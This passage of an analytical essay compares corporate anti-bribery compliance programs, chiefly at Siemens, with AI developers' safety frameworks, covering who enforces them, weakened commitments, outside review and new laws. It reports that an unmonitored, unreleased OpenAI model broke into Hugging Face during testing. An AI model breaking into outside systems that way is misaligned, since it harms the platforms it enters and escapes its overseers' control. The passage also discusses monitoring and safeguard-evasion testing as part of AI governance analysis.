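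Most of the new program came too late to have caused this first drop. The figures end in September 2007, a month before the amnesty began. Siemens (2019) writes that it developed its compliance system in 2007 and 2008, initially in response to the criminal investigations. Employees already had rules against bribery in 2005. The change came in November 2006, when police arrested some of the people who had broken those rules and the company began to tighten its controls.

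Part of the drop may have occurred because Siemens left its communications network business, which had run some of the company's largest slush funds. If another company takes over a business that pays bribes, the bribes disappear from the seller's accounts even if nobody's behavior changes.

Evidence on the years after 2008 is thinner. In 2013, Meng-Lin Liu, a former compliance officer in Siemens's healthcare business in China, sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he reported improper payments connected with sales of medical equipment in China and North Korea. American courts dismissed the case because the whistleblower law he relied on did not protect him abroad, so they never decided whether his allegations were true.

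In 2024, Siemens Energy Inc., an American company that belonged to Siemens until 2020, pleaded guilty to a fraud conspiracy and agreed to pay $104 million. Its employees had used competitors' confidential information in a 2019 bid for a gas turbine project. The conspiracy did not involve bribing officials, but it took place more than a decade after the overhaul.

Neither case suggests that Siemens returned to bribery on the old scale. But investigators have probably not searched the company as thoroughly since 2008, so the small number of known cases is weaker evidence than the figures for 2007.

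### Whether anti-corruption efforts are more than talk

Data on many companies can show whether those with stronger programs behave differently. *Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts* (Healy and Serafeim, 2012) covers 480 of the world's largest companies. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, had rated each company from 0 to 50 in 2007, based on what the company published about its policies, training, reporting channels and similar efforts. The average score was 16.9, and a quarter of the companies scored below 4.

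Companies scored higher if they had recently faced a corruption case, listed their shares in the United States or came from countries that enforced bribery laws more strongly. Companies that face more outside enforcement therefore tend to publicly report more effort, though this could be the window dressing that Krawiec described.

To test this, Healy and Serafeim predicted each company's score from its country, industry, exposure to enforcement and other features. A company that scored 35 when its predicted score was 25 had made 10 points more effort than predicted. Companies that exceeded their predicted scores had fewer news articles linking them to corruption over the next three years, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier allegations and total news coverage. Healy and Serafeim acknowledge that journalists may simply look less closely at companies with good policies.

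Their results on sales are harder to explain if the programs existed only on paper, because such programs should not reduce a company's sales. Companies with strong programs increased their sales in highly corrupt regions by an average of 2.6% over three years, compared with 14.1% for those with weak programs, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the later published version. However, the faster growth brought little benefit to shareholders, because companies with weak programs became less profitable as they grew in those regions. Bribes, which averaged 3.2% of sales in a sample of corrupt deals at Siemens, may be one reason.

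Companies with strong programs might instead sell different products, such as expensive equipment that poorer countries buy less of. Healy and Serafeim therefore repeated the analysis for 72 companies that sold basic commodities and found similar results. But they had only one year of ratings, so they could not follow companies as their programs improved.

The study's method also limits what it can show about Siemens. It subtracts the score predicted by enforcement and other circumstances from each company's actual score, so it tests whether companies that do more than expected behave better. A company that builds a strong program only because prosecutors forced it to might score exactly as expected. The study therefore supports the view that some programs are sincere, but it doesn't show whether programs built under pressure work.

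Enforcement against competitors may also help, by reducing the sales a company loses when it stops paying bribes. If the scanner maker stops and its competitors don't, its salesmen lose orders and its managers have a reason to relax the rules. Goldman and Zeume's *Who Benefits from Anti-Corruption Enforcement* found that anti-bribery cases reduced local corruption and made competition fairer. A study summarized in the D'Amore-McKim School of Business' *How Home Country Experience Shapes Multinational Strategies in Corrupt Markets* found that companies are less likely to pay bribes abroad if their home countries consistently enforce the law.

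### Separating the program from the prosecution

Within about three years, Siemens faced threats from prosecutors, replaced its leaders, greatly expanded its compliance staff, gave headquarters control of payments, and came under a monitor. Supporters of compliance programs can point to the new controls, and those who emphasize leadership can point to the new chief executive. Krawiec could reply that the company's earlier rules did little until police arrived. Even the change in leadership was partly a result of the prosecution, since the company replaced its old leaders because of the scandal.

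The drop in bribery came before the amnesty and the monitor, so they can't have caused it, but they may have kept bribery low afterward. Employees might have returned to their old habits once the investigation ended if there had been no compliance program, though the company might never have paid for 500 compliance staff without the investigation.

In *Taking Stock of Ethics and Compliance Programs as Anticorruption Mechanisms* (2024), Chaves and Raufflet argue for studying outside enforcement and company programs together. Regulators have delegated some responsibility for deterring corruption to companies, so a program is one stage in a process that starts with the law. The review, due to appear in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, found that research on these programs is scattered across specialties, and it proposes a framework to connect research on regulators, companies and employees.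 It does not pool the results into an estimate of how much programs reduce corruption.

Chaves's earlier thesis, *Ethics and Compliance Programs as Organizational Anticorruption Strategies* (2022), shows why a large program after a scandal is weak evidence of changed conduct. Chaves examines how Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, used its new program to restore its reputation after a corruption scandal. The company presented itself first as a victim, then as resilient, and finally as a "beacon of integrity". Siemens describes its own compliance system as a competitive advantage.

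Siemens could have learned more from its overhaul by sending support teams to the 56 high-risk businesses in random order and having auditors check the same kinds of payments at all of them. Every business would have had the same new leaders and faced the same prosecutors, so any difference between those already visited and those still waiting would probably have come from the program.

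## What the findings imply for AI developers' safety policies

Siemens had rules against bribery for years before police and prosecutors made it follow them. The companies that build the most capable AI models also write their own safety rules, and until 2026 almost nobody outside the companies could enforce them.

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards or limits follow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). All three cover models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and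 models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

Each framework links a level of capability to a response. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI decided that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this level requires stronger safeguards.

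Other thresholds are harder to measure. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In its illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. Honest researchers can disagree about whether a company has crossed this threshold, whereas a salesman who pads his expenses knows he has broken a rule.

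### Who enforces the frameworks and who can change them

Good conduct is more closely linked to enforcing a code than to having one, so it matters a great deal who enforces a safety framework. At all three companies, the company's own leaders are the main enforcers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and the board can reverse them. Google requires an internal body to accept a written safety case before the company widely releases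 a model that has reached a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. At Wells Fargo, the risk officer was weak because she reported to the executive whose division she was supposed to check. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting staff report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member. But Anthropic promises only "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a proven violation, so an employee can't tell what would happen to a chief executive who broke the rules.

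Enron's board voted on each exception for Fastow. An AI developer can avoid the need for exceptions by changing its framework before it acts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed, which is more disclosure than most companies give about waivers.

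The frameworks also contain exceptions for competition. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promises to say so publicly. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if necessary when it has a clear lead or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. In a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

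### Deadlines, pay and detection

AI developers face pressure to release a better model before their competitors do, much as Wells Fargo's bankers faced pressure to meet sales goals. Safety work slows releases down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs. With the same number of chips, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks.

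None of the eight governance measures in Anthropic's policy deals with pay or release dates. Siemens at least tied part of its senior managers' bonuses to compliance. Many employees of AI developers own shares or options, so they gain if a new model succeeds. If the view that pay drives behavior is right, the policy's omission of pay and release dates matters more than the wording of any threshold.

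Deadlines can distort safety work too. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It later extended the interval to six months.

Employees would most likely be the ones to reveal a violation. Anthropic must share its complete Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them, with at least 200 employees. It must also accept anonymous reports of violations, protect the people who make them, and update the board on these reports every quarter. These requirements are sensible, but because of the detection confound, a quarter without reports would not show that nobody broke the policy.

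A company that monitors only the models it already considers dangerous will miss the ones it has misjudged. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all its most capable models during an important stage of training. It aims for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, so it may well record more incidents even if its models behave better.

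### What outsiders can check

Anthropic must have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were safe. Anthropic must also get a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves important information out of the public version.

The second duty may depend on how Anthropic reads its own definition of a highly capable model. The policy calls a model highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold for automated research. In a November 10, 2026 filing for its share offering, the company wrote that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in a document dated the day before, the company wrote that it did not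 think its newest released model met the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a model that makes a full review compulsory.

Anthropic has allowed outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is based on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report, so a reader of the public report could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

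Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This gives the public more than it got from the monitor at Siemens, where a news organization had to sue to see the monitor's reports.

OpenAI began something similar in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are assessing its models and safeguards, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's policy gives its reviewers some independence, because the Trust must approve them and they can't have a financial interest in the company.

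### The record of adherence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that AI developers had made to the US government since 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only what companies had made public, and describing security measures in detail can help a thief, so the 17% average is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

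The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in its December 2025 safety index. Its grades reflect what the institute thinks companies should do, as well as whether they keep their promises.

Some companies have published safety reports late or not at all:

- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It called the March version experimental. When 60 British politicians accused it of breaking an international commitment, Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.
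- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It said that the model was not at the frontier of AI and so did not need one.
- **xAI,** which is now part of SpaceX, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. An adviser said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish results until August.

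When a report is late, people are already using the model before outsiders can check the company's judgment. This doesn't mean that the model was dangerous or untested. Google and OpenAI each defended themselves by classifying their model as something their promise did not cover, much as Enron's directors said they had applied the code rather than waived it.

Companies have also disclosed failures themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its first policy. It completed a round of tests three days late, and it changed the tasks in one test without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

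The missing techniques matter more than the three days, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic responded by tracking compliance better and relaxing the rules, including the testing interval and the required safety margin. It argued that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. That may be true, but it means the company discovered it had promised something it could not deliver.

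The most direct legal test so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken a new California law by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. When a company writes, interprets and enforces its own rule, it can nearly always interpret the rule in a way that makes it compliant.

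Even the staffing of OpenAI's safety work is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Commitments that companies have weakened

The table lists some of the main amendments that loosened a commitment.

| Date | Earlier commitment | Change | Company's reason |
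|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic would define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dropped | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI would not release a model with more than "medium" risk | OpenAI may release a highly capable model with sufficient safeguards | Simpler categories that show when safeguards are needed |
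| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger is misuse by many users |
| February 2026 | Anthropic would reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors did | The strictest measures became recommendations for the whole industry | If careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace |

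The change at OpenAI was smaller than it looks. Its old rule also allowed a dangerous capability if the safeguards were good enough, because it rated risk after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided, and that some praised the clearer categories and increased attention to new threats.

The timing of Anthropic's change in May 2025 is harder to defend. The company narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Its reasoning may be sound, but when a company changes a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the requirement to improve it or to make it easier to meet.

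Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the original's central promise. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

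Other amendments have made Anthropic's policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review, and since July the company has had to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. These changes mainly improve disclosure, while the changes in the table loosened limits on what the companies may do.

### Whether frameworks discipline companies or decorate them

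Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks published safety practices put pressure on the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a framework can influence companies that never signed it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures.

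A framework may also force a company to finish work it would otherwise postpone. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program. Anthropic, which graded the result itself, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early, although it had been only moderately confident of success.

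OpenAI's response to Astra is better evidence because it delayed the company's own work. OpenAI had defined a critical level of hacking ability in advance, and when Astra seemed close to it, the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. But the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for the company's new safeguards, so we cannot tell how much the framework achieved by itself.

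Critics think the documents leave too much to the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the structure of the 2025 version but argues that it "isn’t much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. GovAI likes Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Krawiec similarly argues that a company can easily copy the outward signs of an effective compliance program.

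Krawiec thought companies built hollow programs to get legal credit. That part of her argument fits the early frameworks poorly, because in 2023 no law rewarded or required a safety framework. Developers may still have hoped to reassure customers or head off regulation, but they also made promises that critics could later hold against them.

Anthropic's latest decision fits the view that leaders matter more than documents. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's policy does not require a pause merely because the company has crossed its research threshold, so the chief executive can also decide to resume releases.

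So far, the evidence that frameworks change what companies measure and publish is stronger than the evidence that they stop leaders from doing what they want. For every limit in the table, the company it was supposed to bind decided to abandon it or make it more flexible.

### Where the comparison with codes breaks down

An AI developer's safety framework mostly governs a few large decisions by senior leaders, such as whether to release a model, whereas a code of conduct governs thousands of small ones, such as whether a banker opens an account without asking the customer. The research on supervisors, hotlines and training therefore applies less well to frameworks, and Enron is a closer comparison than Wells Fargo. That comparison is discouraging, because codes are weakest against executives when misconduct is profitable.

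Large AI developers make few major releases, which makes outside checking easier. A reviewer could examine every one, unlike the millions of accounts that Wells Fargo opened. A developer could also make some violations difficult to commit, as Siemens did when it restricted bank accounts. For example, its software could block a large training run from starting until monitoring is on.

The difference may not last, because AI systems now do much of the daily work at these companies. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and search it for worrying behavior by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". A developer may soon have more daily acts to supervise than a bank does, although most of the actors will be AI systems rather than employees who can fear dismissal.

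The second difference is that frameworks are meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe without a framework, and a good framework halves that chance. The chance of getting through 50 releases without a catastrophe would be 95.1% without the framework and 97.5% with it, so a clean record is almost no evidence of whether the framework works. Researchers can't track a rate of misconduct as they can for false expense claims. Braithwaite recommends measuring harm for corporate crime, but here that would mean waiting for the disaster.

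A cosmetic safety framework is easier to maintain because nothing visible goes wrong for a long time. Smaller failures are also more valuable as evidence for the same reason. Outsiders can count late reports, skipped tests and incidents like the one at Hugging Face if companies disclose them.

Finally, AI researchers probably have more power over their employer than Wells Fargo's branch staff had, because the bank could easily replace them. A leading AI researcher is expensive to replace and can move to a competitor, so company leaders have more reason to listen to objections. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. These conditions make safety frameworks more likely to work, because employees can enforce a promise that no regulator enforces.

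Share ownership, however, gives employees a reason not to object to a release, since objecting may lower the value of their own holdings. Their bargaining power could also disappear. A model would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Researchers would then have the least leverage over the company when it most needed its safeguards.

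### From voluntary promises to law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and give its employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

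New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect in 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Union has much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

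Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $500 million by delaying a model for a month. A $1 million American penalty would not make the delay worthwhile even if the company were certain to get caught. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion, so the maximum fine would outweigh the loss if the chance of paying it were more than one in three. The smaller American penalties may still work through bad publicity and lawsuits, and by giving employees a clear legal violation to report.

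GovAI points out that the voluntary frameworks provided a basis for these laws. This suggests that the frameworks achieved something, since lawmakers could require practices that companies had already shown to be possible.

Like the duty to disclose waivers, making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. Separate documents may simply be clearer, but they may also leave the more ambitious promises outside the reach of regulators.

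Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, tests and audits, as well as outside evaluators who work inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A law that binds every developer would also address Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its policy, which was that careful companies fall behind careless ones.

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments for now. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that it signed an accord with leading AI companies in September 2026, and that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force responsible for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, names the six companies that met with the task force: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI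 and SpaceX. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies' boards are also to carry out reviews in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These are the standard parts of a compliance program, and companies can have all of them without changing how they decide on a release. The auditors' independence will depend on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish their findings. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The monitor at Siemens reported to authorities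 that could punish the company, but an AI developer that ignores its auditor will face a penalty only if it also breaks a law.
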